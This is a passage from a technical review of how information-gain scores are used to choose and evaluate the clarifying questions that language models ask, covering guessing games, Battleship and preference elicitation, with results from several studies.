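Starting with the answer also makes the current belief depend on the question. In the example, the model first put the chance of "morning" at 50%, but the second set of numbers implies 60%. Merely considering a question shouldn't change what the asker believes about the traveller. The method also took 41 hours on a set of 100 animals, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM, and it identified fewer of the animals.

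### Beliefs read directly from the model

A simpler approach is to prompt the model for its belief in each hypothesis. Dong and colleagues prompt it for a probability for each one, add a question and an imagined answer to the conversation, and then prompt it again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model rate from 0 to 10 how consistent a reply is with each hypothesis, and turn the ratings into weights.

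Choudhury and colleagues found two faults in the beliefs they drew from models without a filter. The first was overconfidence. When they asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, most replies were one of a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh.

Second, models neglected earlier answers. After being told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini proposed 15 candidates, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. If all 15 had equal weight, "Is this person male?" would score 0.57 bits, even though it had already been answered.

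Overconfidence has the opposite effect on the score. An almost certain belief has little entropy to reduce, so every question about it scores close to zero. An assistant that relied on VoI would stop asking questions and act on its best guess.

Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a good series of questions covers different subjects, so the model has to combine largely unrelated facts. The second is that a model cannot recognise a particular user's wishes from its training data. These tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may keep better track of a conversation.

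A more basic problem is that restated beliefs need not follow the rules of probability. Under Bayesian updating, the beliefs after each possible answer, weighted by the chance of that answer, average out to the belief before asking. This is why VoI can't be negative. Suppose a model assigns an 80% chance that the user wants still water, then lowers it to 60% after either imagined answer to an irrelevant question. If a correct guess scores 1, the estimated VoI is −0.2, and a scorer would notice the error because the value is negative. But if the model raised the chance to 95% after either answer, the estimated VoI would be 0.15, and a scorer would have no such sign that the estimate was wrong.

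### Questions as programs

Grand and colleagues calculate the probability of each answer by running code rather than asking the language model for it. In their Battleship game, a model translates each question into a short Python program that takes a complete board and returns true or false. The system generates many boards that fit the tiles revealed so far and runs the program on each one. The weighted share of boards for which the program returns true is the probability of a "yes".

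Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" on 300 of 1,000 equally weighted boards. If the player who answers is wrong 10% of the time, the asker will hear "yes" 34% of the time, and the question's EIG is 0.46 bits. After the reply, the system multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with it by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1. It then rescales the weights and replaces unlikely boards with copies of likely ones. This procedure is called sequential Monte Carlo.

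This is the most trustworthy of the estimates because the probabilities come from counting boards, but its weak point is translating questions into programs. Grand and colleagues collected 931 questions from human players and found that only 59% were clear and answerable from the board alone. The rest depended on earlier shots or messages, or were vague or ambiguous. For example, "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" can't be translated without knowing which ship the players were discussing. When one player asked, "Is red close to green?", their partner said no, but all the researchers who labelled the question said yes. A program has to set a specific distance for "close", and the resulting EIG holds only for that distance.

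The method also needs a way to generate complete worlds. Battleship has rules for placing ships, but no comparable rules exist for generating people who want coffee. Grand and colleagues suggest that systems could learn such a generator, perhaps as code. If a language model has to supply it, overconfidence may again distort the estimates.

### Scoring without a list of candidates

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) wanted to score open questions such as "What material is it made of?" without listing the objects the asker might have in mind. They track a belief over concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After each exchange, a separate model called the interpreter names up to five concepts and scores each from −1 to 1 for how strongly the answer supports it. A score of −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic".

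The belief starts empty. When the interpreter names a concept already in the belief, the system multiplies that concept's probability by e raised to the power of its score. A new concept enters with a weight of e raised to the power of its score. The system then rescales all the values to add up to 100%. The information gain is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one.

The formula has trouble with new concepts, because their old probability is zero and the KL divergence divides by it. Hutson and colleagues replace the zero with 10^−12. If a new concept ends up with a probability of 0.3, it adds

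0.3 × ln(0.3 / 10^−12) ≈ 7.9 nats

to the score. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) A concept that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.33 nats, so being new multiplies the credit by 24. The size of this bonus is arbitrary. With a floor of 10^−6, the new concept would add 3.8 nats instead of 7.9.

Hutson and colleagues give the example of an object that is "shiny and metallic", for which the interpreter might score "metal" at 0.9, "steel" at 0.7 and "aluminum" at 0.6. If all three concepts are new, together they receive 86% of the belief, and the answer scores 22.5 nats, or about 32 bits, although identifying one of the game's 858 objects takes only 9.7 bits. Every concept is new at the start of a game, so the first question scores between 26.0 and 27.6 nats by this formula, almost regardless of what the question is.

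The concepts also overlap. A toaster can be metal, steel and a kitchen appliance at once, but the probabilities must add up to 100%, so evidence that it is a kitchen appliance lowers the probability of "metal". The score is better understood as a measure of how much new material an answer introduces. That may be a useful sign of progress in a guessing game, but it isn't a reduction in uncertainty about the object.

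The score is also sensitive to the cutoff below which the system drops unlikely concepts. By the formula, a dropped concept counts as new if it comes up again. Hutson and colleagues tried several cutoffs on 40 games. Games with higher average scores tended to be shorter with the 35% cutoff they adopted (correlation −0.78), but longer with a 65% cutoff (correlation +0.45).

Their second score uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that knives are sharp and people use them for cutting. Every object in the database starts as a candidate. The system finds the concepts closest in meaning to the answer and keeps the objects linked to at least one of them. The gain is the drop in log2 of the number of candidates.

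This number has a clearer meaning because it counts actual objects. But the system keeps any object that matches at least one property in the answer, so a more detailed answer can eliminate fewer objects. For example, if the answer is "shiny and metallic", the system keeps everything that is shiny or metallic. The filter can also delete the right object if ConceptNet lacks the relevant link, and that mistake would count as information, as in the city game.

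### Disagreement between answers

A scorer can also use the assistant's responses instead of hypotheses about the user. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives a request to five different language models and groups their responses by meaning. If all five responses mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If one differs from the other four, the entropy is 0.50 nats, which is above the threshold of 0.45 and suggests that the request needs clarification.

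One of the five models writes three candidate questions, each with a simulated user reply. All five models then respond again after seeing the question and reply, and the question's score is the fall in the entropy of their responses. If the responses to "Recommend some coffee shops" first split three, one and one, their entropy is 0.95 nats. If all five agree after the user names a neighbourhood, the entropy falls to zero and the question scores 0.95. Yang and colleagues use the highest-scoring question from each set of three as training data.

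This score is described as information gain, but it measures the realised gain from one simulated reply. A question may score well because the simulated user happened to give a helpful answer. The risk is greater because the same model writes the question and the reply in one step, so it may generate a reply that suits its question. Sampling several replies and averaging their scores would bring the result closer to an expected gain, but each extra reply would require five more responses.

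Disagreement between models is also different from uncertainty about the user. All five models might recommend the same famous coffee shops to someone who only wants a quiet place to work, or disagree about a difficult fact that the user can't help with. A useful reply can even increase disagreement. The models may give similar lists of generic gifts, then quite different ones once they are told the gift is for a retired sailor. The question would score below zero even though every list had improved.

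Yang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They have another model judge whether the request is missing something important, and a further model settles any conflict between that judgment and the entropy score. The two conflicted on 52% of the requests in their training data, so many verdicts would have been different if they had used entropy alone.

The result also depends on which models generate the responses. In IN3, a benchmark of vague instructions, 88% of requests are labeled as needing clarification. Yang and colleagues used entropy to flag 34% of the requests when they drew repeated responses from one model, and 73% when they used five models. In CLAMBER, another benchmark, where half of the requests need clarification, the figures were 31% and 61%. A single model tends to repeat its own interpretation, while a group of models also disagrees about requests that are clear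 enough.

### Whose uncertainty the score measures

Each of these methods measures the uncertainty of a different party:

| Method | Whose belief | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pedrozo and colleagues | The scorer's, as a list of cities | Realised |
| Choudhury and colleagues | The asker's, after filtering | Expected |
| Grand and colleagues | An ideal observer's, approximated with sampled boards | Expected |
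| Hutson and colleagues | An interpreter model's, or a list from ConceptNet | Realised |
| Yang and colleagues | A group of models', as disagreement between responses | Realised, for a simulated reply |

An assistant choosing a question has to use its own belief, but that belief is a bad basis for ranking models. A model that forgets the answer to "Is this person male?" would get credit for asking again, while a model that remembers it would get none. To compare models fairly, the scorer needs a belief that doesn't depend on the asker's mistakes.

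The ideal observer in Battleship applies Bayes' rule to every answer so far, so the same question in the same position gets the same score whether a person or a model asks it. A question scores zero if the player could have worked out the answer, even if they hadn't.

Scoring a question by the scorer's belief can also be unfair to the asker. In one version of the city game, the asker doesn't see the list of 40 cities. It might sensibly ask whether the city has more than a million people, but the question would score zero because every city on the list does. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own score, which doesn't show what the asking model believes or whether its beliefs are coherent. However, they can apply it to any transcript, including those of games played by people.

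In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), the system chooses questions by their EIG under an approximate belief, while the evaluator uses the exact Bayesian belief as a reference. In two of the paper's tasks, working out how a circuit behaves and finding a secret word, the hidden state determines the correct answer to every question. No one can compute an exact belief about what a stranger wants from a coffee shop, so any score for a question about that depends on an estimate of people's preferences.

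## What do guessing games show about the scores?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. Most tests of information scores use this game or a relative of it, because it leaves out most of what makes a question hard to score. There is one right answer and all wrong guesses are equally bad, so there is no difference in stakes like the one between the question about nuts and the question about water. A perfect player's performance is also easy to calculate. If there are 16 candidates and the player may ask any yes/no question, it can halve the candidates each time and identify the right one in four questions, which is the fewest any strategy can guarantee.

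Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, also compare the game to conversational search, recommendation and medical diagnosis. Hartmann and colleagues add that the game requires planning, since a player has to divide up the possibilities before making educated guesses. An early study by Bertolazzi and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, computed the EIG of questions in this game, but Pedrozo and colleagues point out that it tested only GPT-3.5-turbo. Later experiments cover many more models and several other games.

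Even in twenty questions, a less informative question can be as good as the most informative one. Suppose 16 candidates remain and the player has one question left before guessing. A question that splits them eight and eight yields 1 bit, while "Is it a zebra?" yields 0.34 bits on average. Either question doubles the chance of a correct guess, from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16. The even split is better only if the player can ask more questions afterwards.

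### Letting the score choose the questions

The most direct test is to choose questions by their score and see whether the player wins more often. Choudhury and colleagues did this with BED-LLM, which drafts 15 questions on each turn and asks the one with the highest EIG. They used sets of 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, and had six language models try to identify each target within 20 questions. They gave the models the category but not the list.

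On average, the success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher with BED-LLM than with direct prompting, in which the model is simply asked for its next question. GPT-4o, for example, identified 45 of the 100 animals with direct prompting and 93 with BED-LLM. The advantage persisted when a different model answered the questions, which matters because a real user won't always answer as the model asking the questions would.

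This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, however. BED-LLM also discards candidates that contradict earlier answers, which improves the player's guesses as well as its questions. Choudhury and colleagues therefore tested versions of the system with one part changed. These are the average success rates over the 18 combinations of model and target set in their main results:

| Method | Average success |
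|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 30% |
| Prompting, with a written thought before each question | 40% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question it judges most informative | 39% |
| BED-LLM, but with the entropy of the reply instead of the EIG | 58% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM, but without discarding contradictory candidates | 27% |

(BED-LLM's lead over direct prompting is 40 points in these 18 combinations, slightly more than the average that the paper gives.)

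The best evidence for the score is the comparison between BED-LLM, which uses it to choose each question, and a version in which the model chooses. Both draft questions and discard candidates in the same way, so the 32-point difference comes from how they choose among the drafts. The models were poor at picking out the good questions they had drafted.

The last row of the table shows that a system that maximised EIG using the model's unfiltered beliefs did slightly worse than one that made no such calculation. With unfiltered beliefs, the calculation may favour a question that the user has already answered, as in the earlier example of the civil rights figures.

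BED-LLM is also slower than direct prompting. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, it took two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games, while direct prompting took 26 minutes. When Choudhury and colleagues let the games run to 50 questions, the gap in success rates between the methods narrowed, because most methods eventually solved the easier cases.

Kobalczyk and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a similar result. The player had ten questions to identify one of 15 animals, and the researchers ran each game five times. After every answer, the player listed ten animals in order of likelihood, and the researchers recorded the right one's rank. The right animal ranked higher when the system chose the question with the highest EIG from five drafts than when the model wrote a single question or chose from the five itself.

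Their system estimated the EIG from only 20 animals that the model had listed. To see whether 20 were enough, Kobalczyk and colleagues compiled a list of 500 animals and counted how many still fitted the answers after each of the first six questions. Fewer animals remained when the system had chosen the questions by EIG, so 20 were enough. The system did noticeably worse when it weighted the 20 animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, which fits the overconfidence that Choudhury and colleagues found.

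Stronger models may gain less from the calculation because they can already work out good questions themselves, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues, the advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Choudhury and colleagues' results show no such decline between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o. In the Battleship experiments of Grand and colleagues, GPT-5's own questions already averaged 0.470 bits out of a possible 0.531. Choosing among several drafts by EIG raised the average to 0.499 bits but didn't improve GPT-5's play.

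### Does more information mean a shorter game?

Researchers also use the scores to measure questions a model chose itself. If a score measures quality, players with higher scores should finish sooner. Several studies report that they do, but part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic alone.

The city game of Pedrozo and colleagues shows the problem most clearly. They tested models with and without written reasoning, and with and without access to the list of 40 cities. Each model played 120 games, three for each city, with a limit of 30 turns. In five of the settings where the model could see the list, it won every game:

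| Model (list of cities visible) | Average turns | Gain per turn | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 7.1 | 0.78 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 8.0 | 0.70 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 8.9 | 0.65 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 0.64 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on language games | 9.6 | 0.63 bits | 5.32 bits |

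The total gain is the same in every row because each player narrows 40 cities down to one. Ranking the models by gain per turn therefore reverses their ranking by number of turns, and the information scores add nothing to the turn counts for these players.

The scores of single questions add new information because they show where in a game a player wasted turns. Pedrozo and colleagues used them to study how the reasoning models chose their questions. They extracted the questions each model had considered in its written reasoning and computed how much information each question would have gained. With the list visible, Qwen3-8B asked the best question it had considered 36% of the time, and Qwen3-30B did so 26% of the time.

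These percentages probably make the models look worse than they were. The larger model's best candidates averaged 1.40 bits, but a yes/no question can't have an expected gain above 1 bit. The "best" question was therefore often the one that would have been luckiest for that city. A player that sensibly asked about Asia would count as having chosen badly if its reasoning had also mentioned Tokyo and the hidden city was Tokyo.

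In Hutson and colleagues' guessing game, the player may ask open questions, and there is no list of candidates. They ran each setting on 858 everyday objects, with a limit of 50 questions. When Llama-3.3-70B played, an increase of one standard deviation in their main score, which tracks a belief over concepts such as "metal", was associated with 43% shorter games. The same increase in the version of the score based on the ConceptNet database was associated with 19% shorter games.

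The correlation between average gain and game length ranged from −0.33 to −0.69 for the language models. It was much stronger for people, at −0.95 for two of the paper's authors and −0.90 for two volunteers, who played 40 games each. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the score may measure how informative a question is in general, though they call the evidence preliminary. Four players are too few to confirm this, and two of them designed the test.

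The scoring itself would also tend to produce a negative correlation between game length and average score per question, because the first question counts for more in a shorter game. The total isn't fixed in this game, but the first question is worth about 27 nats almost regardless of what it is, because every concept is new at that point. If every later question scored exactly 5 nats, a game of five questions would average 9.4 nats per question and a game of 20 would average 6.1, even though all the later questions were equally good.

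This effect should be strongest in short games, so it may partly explain the strong correlations for people, whose games averaged 7 and 9.2 questions. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's games were just as short when it had to ask open questions, averaging 6.9, and its correlation was only −0.45. A fairer test would use the gain from the first few questions to predict how many more the player needed.

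Hutson and colleagues found better evidence for their score when they used its results to restrict the questions Llama could ask. The average gain fell sharply when a player asked several questions of the same type in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When they prohibited consecutive questions of the same type, Llama's success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. Open questions also scored higher, but they made up only 5.9% of those the model asked. When they required open questions, apart from direct guesses, its success rate rose to 97.4%. The success rate doesn't depend on the information score, so using these improvements as evidence for the score isn't circular.

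The amount of information in each answer helps explain the rise from open questions. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so even a player who had the list of 858 objects would need an average of at least 9.7 yes/no questions to identify one. An open question such as "What is it made of?" can rule out far more than half of the candidates at once. Llama averaged 8.3 questions in the games it won with open questions.

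### Games with a fixed number of questions

Another way to avoid the circularity is to give every player the same number of questions. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) does this with six recent models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The asker sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and must find out which one a second copy of the same model has. The second copy sees only its paragraph and the question, and replies "yes" or "no". With 1,024 paragraphs, the asker has ten questions, so it needs a full bit from each to be certain of winning.

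Across 408 games, models whose questions yielded more information won more often, with a correlation of 0.88. Every game with the same number of paragraphs had the same number of questions, so the correlation is not just an effect of game length.

The correlation rests on only six models, though, and may reflect the quality of the answers as well as the questions. Potash estimated the information from how evenly the replies divided between "yes" and "no". For the opening question, the share of "yes" replies ranged across models from 49% down to 22%, which corresponds to at most 0.76 bits. A low share can mean that the question was too narrow or that the second copy wrongly answered "no". Claude Opus 5 won the fewest games, 28 of 68, and wrong answers caused 82% of its failures. Potash inspected 34 of the model's clearest mistakes, and 32 were a wrong "no". Such mistakes lose games and also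 lower the share of "yes" replies, so they would produce a correlation even if all six models asked equally good questions.

Small faults also add up quickly in the game. For the five stronger models, Potash found that each round went right about 92.8% of the time, regardless of how many rounds there were. At that rate, the chance that ten rounds in a row go right is 0.928^10, or 47%.

Two models gained a full bit per question, and they were the only ones that sometimes divided the paragraphs by title. For example, a player can ask whether the title begins with a letter from A to M. Such questions can split the paragraphs exactly in half, which questions about the subject rarely do. In games with 32 or more paragraphs, the two models used titles in about a quarter of their questions.

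This is a clever way to win the game, but a poor model for a clarifying question. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, found the same habit when they prompted models to split a list of items as evenly as possible. They changed the prompt to prohibit such questions because people may find them hard to answer. In some uses they would be impossible to answer, because the person answering doesn't already know the solution, as they would in twenty questions. A patient or a driver knows only the symptoms, so a driver can't say whether the name of a car's fault begins with a letter from A to M.

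### Information that the player does not use

An informative answer helps only if the player remembers it and draws the right conclusion. In the city game, when the list of cities was hidden and Qwen3-8B didn't write out its reasoning, its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty by the scorer's count. That would leave little more than one city on the scorer's list, yet the model won only 8% of its games. Qwen3-30B with written reasoning removed only slightly more, 5.11 bits, and won 93%.

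Part of the explanation is that the scorer started with a list of 40 cities, while the player, who didn't have this list, had to consider every city in the world. A few answers might leave only one city on the scorer's list but dozens for the player to consider. The scorer may also have deleted some cities by mistake.

But Qwen3-8B won 94% of its games under the same conditions when it did write out its reasoning, so the hidden list didn't make the game impossible. Its total gain in those games averaged the full 5.32 bits, so the scorer's list shrank to one city even in the games that the model lost. The total gain measures how much a player who had the list and made no mistakes would learn from the answers, rather than how much the actual player learned.

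Battleship lets researchers measure how good a player's questions are separately from how well the player uses the answers, because players fire shots as well as ask questions. A Captain searches an 8-by-8 grid for four hidden ships and may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards. They then had language models play three games on each of the same boards, with GPT-5 answering the questions.

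Many of the weaker models' questions were useless. Llama-4-Scout, a small model, could have worked out the answers to 18.5% of its questions from what it already knew, and GPT-4o could have done so for 14.6%, so these questions had an EIG of zero. Grand and colleagues then had each model draft up to ten questions and used their sampled boards to select the one with the highest EIG. This almost eliminated the useless questions and nearly doubled the average EIG of Llama-4-Scout's questions. The maximum EIG is 0.531 bits because the calculation assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, and the best model's average with this selection was 94.2% of that maximum.

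The selector solved the problem it was meant to solve, but it hardly improved the weaker models' play. The targeting score in this table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship tiles that the player found:

| Player | Questions per game | Average EIG | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 bits | 0.615 |
| Program that asks nothing and fires at the likeliest tile | 0 | – | 0.614 |
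| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 bits | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, questions selected by EIG | 14.8 | 0.469 bits | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shots selected from sampled boards | 14.3 | 0.266 bits | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, questions and shots both selected | 13.9 | 0.479 bits | 0.741 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 bits | 0.716 |

With the question selector, Llama-4-Scout obtained about 7 bits of information per game (14.8 questions at 0.469 bits each). People obtained about 2.9 bits but played far better. The model had the information but didn't use it to choose good shots. When a program chose the model's shots by calculating where the ships were likely to be, the model's score rose from 0.367 to 0.685, even though its questions were barely better.

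The same questions also helped more when the player could use the answers. Selecting Llama-4-Scout's questions by EIG raised its targeting score by 0.026 when it chose its own shots and by 0.056 when the program chose them. For GPT-4o, the gains were similar, at 0.021 and 0.026. For both models, having the program choose the shots helped far more than selecting the questions.

People did well compared with these two models, even though their questions averaged 0.351 bits, about two thirds of the maximum. Grand and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred information that was easy to interpret. This preference may be sensible, because a slightly less informative question can be more useful if the player can see at once what the answer means for the next shot.

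But a program that asked no questions matched the people's results. It sampled possible boards and always fired at the tile most likely to contain a ship, which nobody could do in their head. Questions did seem to help the human players, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Good questions and careful calculation can partly replace each other in this game, so a player's final score alone is a weak measure of how good its questions were.

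Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, in which players identify a person by features such as age and facial hair. The success rate rose from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 30% to 72% for Llama-4-Scout. These figures are for systems that selected both questions and guesses, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from asking better questions.

Newer models seem to make better use of the answers they receive. In Potash's game, only 2% to 4% of losses came from a final guess that contradicted the answers the asker had received. Nearly all the others came from wrong answers, or from questions that failed to separate the target from another paragraph. But the problem hasn't disappeared. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks that include twenty questions. It records whether a player's questions uncovered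 enough to determine the answer, separately from whether the player then answered correctly. Models given the same finished dialogue could still differ in whether they got the answer right.

### The average game and the worst game

EIG is an average over the hypotheses, so a player that maximises it may need many questions to identify a few of them. This matters if one of those few is a dangerous disease. Cui and colleagues therefore designed Game of Thought, a system that assumes an opponent picks the target that is hardest to find and computes a strategy that does as well as possible in that worst case.

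The best strategy is usually to choose questions partly at random. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates: Oppenheimer, which counts as both a person and a film, Alan Turing, and the film *A Beautiful Mind*. The player can ask whether the target is related to codes, is a film, or is a person. Each question singles out one candidate, since only Oppenheimer is unrelated to codes, only Turing isn't a film, and only *A Beautiful Mind* isn't a person.

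If the player always starts with the same question, an opponent can pick one of the other two candidates, and the player will need two questions every time. If the player picks its first question at random, it has a one in three chance of identifying the target immediately, whichever target the opponent chose, so it needs 1.67 questions on average. All three questions have the same EIG, 0.92 bits, so a player that relies on EIG has no reason to vary its choice.

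For larger games, the system has a language model propose three questions at each step and looks three steps ahead. Cui and colleagues compared it with Uncertainty of Thought, an earlier system that looks equally far ahead but maximises expected information gain. This table gives the number of questions each method needed for its hardest target, with GPT-4.1 as the model:

| Candidates | log2 N | Game of Thought | Information-gain planner | Direct prompting |
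|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 4.6 | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 59 car faults | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 100 diseases | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 128 foods, animals and other items | 7.0 | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 136 common items | 7.1 | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |

The planner that maximised information gain did better than direct prompting on four of the five lists, even though it wasn't designed for the worst case. Game of Thought needed 0.8 to 1.6 fewer questions than that planner. Because Game of Thought makes random choices, its figures are averages over ten games for each target, and a single game could take longer. In tests with 100 diseases, the two planners needed about the same number of questions on average, so Game of Thought's better worst case came with little loss in average performance.

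No method came close to the ideal of log2 N questions. Even Game of Thought needed between 2 and 5.6 more for its hardest target. The ideal assumes that the player can always find a question that divides the remaining candidates in half, but natural questions about symptoms or breeds often don't. For such lists, log2 N may be impossible for any player to reach, so it is fairer to compare a model with other players who can ask the same questions.

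Information gain did worse when the candidates differed in importance. Cui and colleagues had a model weight each disease and car fault from 1 to 10 for severity and urgency, then multiplied the number of questions by the target's weight. For the diseases, the worst result was 78 with Game of Thought, 110 with the information-gain planner and 116 with direct prompting. For the common items, which had random weights, the information-gain planner scored 227, slightly worse than direct prompting at 224. Looking further ahead barely helped the planner because it was still maximizing information gain rather than minimizing the worst weighted result.

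As an extreme example, Cui and colleagues gave one of the 25 breeds a weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 1. The best first question is then whether the target is that breed, because if it is, each further question counts as 100. If all 25 breeds are equally likely, that question has an EIG of only 0.24 bits, while a question that divides the breeds almost evenly has an EIG of nearly 1 bit.

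Game of Thought consistently found the best strategy when the researchers added this question to its options. It did much worse without the question, because it can only choose among questions the language model proposes.

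## Do the scores pick good questions about a person's preferences?

A guessing game has one fixed answer, and a list of candidates can contain it. But nobody can list every taste in news or films a person might have, and people describe their tastes in degrees. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask people what they liked to read. One participant said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. A scorer that deletes every candidate an answer contradicts, as in the city game, would be hard to apply here because it's unclear which tastes this answer contradicts. People may also have no preference about something until someone asks.

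### Asking without a score

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, without using an information score. They called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). Their 388 participants had five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes/no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled articles from an existing collection.

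GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the person's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes. On the measure that rewards speed, GATE did better than written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions for all three subjects, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance for the stolen bread case. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

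People were also poor at describing what they wanted. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with a person's written description than with no information about the person. A prompted model that simply asks questions is therefore a respectable baseline that an information score has to improve on.

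### Shopping as a guessing game

In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) set up 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of one type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. GPT-4 played a shopper who wanted one of the ten and answered yes/no questions. On each turn, their system had GPT-4 draft eight questions and asked the one with the largest expected reduction in entropy, or uncertainty about which product the shopper wanted. They compared this system with GPT-4 acting as a salesperson and with GPT-4 told to think before each question.

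All three methods used the same procedure to pick a product based on the answers, so only the questions differed. The entropy method did better than the other two from the second question on, and it did better after three questions than they did after four. The score clearly improved the questions, but the task was still a guessing game with ten candidates and one right answer.

Real shoppers usually like several products to different degrees. Suppose the two remaining phone cases differ only in their shade of blue. A question that separates them yields 1 bit, even if the shopper doesn't care about the shade. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore also tried a graded reward, which gave partial credit for products that shared attributes with the target, and their method still did better than the alternatives. The system also treated every answer as certain, which is a harder problem for real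 use because one careless reply would permanently rule out the right product.

### Comparisons chosen by expected information gain

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, replaced the list of products with a list of features. Their system, OPEN, learns about a reader's taste in news as follows:

1. GPT-4 names ten features that may matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
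2. The system gives each feature an unknown weight, which is positive if the reader likes the feature and negative if not. It starts with more uncertainty about the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers choices between two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the choice with the highest EIG about the weights.
4. GPT-4 puts this choice into words and makes up an example for each side.
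5. The reader chooses, the system updates its belief about the weights, and the process repeats from step 3.

Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and so 990 possible choices between two different pairs, few enough to score every one.

OPEN also allows for noisy answers. It adds up the weights of each article's features and uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reader chooses the first article with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first total minus the second. Suppose d is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Even given the value of d, OPEN could predict the choice correctly only 73% of the time, so the question's EIG is 0.16 bits. If d were equally likely to be 3 or −3, OPEN could predict the choice correctly 95% of the time, and the EIG would be 0.72 bits. The score is therefore higher for choices that the reader is likely to feel strongly about, one way or the other.

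The experiment had about 40 people in each group. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two real New York Times articles 15 times. Handa and colleagues measured how much the answers improved predictions of those choices, with more credit for early improvement. They combined different ways of asking and predicting, which helps to show what caused the gain:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Which did better |
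|---|---|---|
| EIG or GPT-4 chose the comparisons | Feature weights predicted the choices | EIG |
| Feature weights or GPT-4 predicted the choices | EIG chose the comparisons | Feature weights |
| GPT-4 asked open questions, or the reader compared articles | GPT-4 predicted the choices | Open questions, by far |
| Readers saw a worded question, or only the features | EIG chose the comparisons and feature weights predicted the choices | Worded question |

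The first row is evidence for the score, because GPT-4 had the same list of features when it wrote its own comparisons. But the question format mattered at least as much. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions it had written without a score worked far better than the comparisons with the highest EIG. As in the guessing game of Hutson and colleagues, an open reply can carry far more information than a choice between two options. The complete system still did best overall because the feature weights made such good use of each choice, although they couldn't use open replies.

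The groups were small, so these comparisons are imprecise. With 40 people making 15 choices each, chance alone would typically shift a group's accuracy by about two percentage points.

Participants found all the methods about equally demanding. Some complained about GPT-4's open questions. One said the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept asking the same thing. But participants' sense of being understood was not a reliable guide. Those who had answered GPT-4's own comparisons felt that these covered their preferences well, but lowered their ratings sharply after seeing the test articles. People also could not easily supply the weights themselves, as their rankings of the ten features by importance predicted their choices poorly.

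### Recommending films

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on a less precisely defined unknown, a paragraph about someone's taste in films. They took the film ratings of 200 real people and had OpenAI's o3 model turn each set into a profile. A language model then played the user in each profile. BED-LLM asked five multiple-choice questions. For each one, it drafted eight candidates and chose the one with the highest EIG over a handful of profiles it had generated. After each answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

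BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from direct prompting, though direct prompting was more competitive here than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the asker and the answerer were models from different families. As in Twenty Questions, this is encouraging for use with real people.

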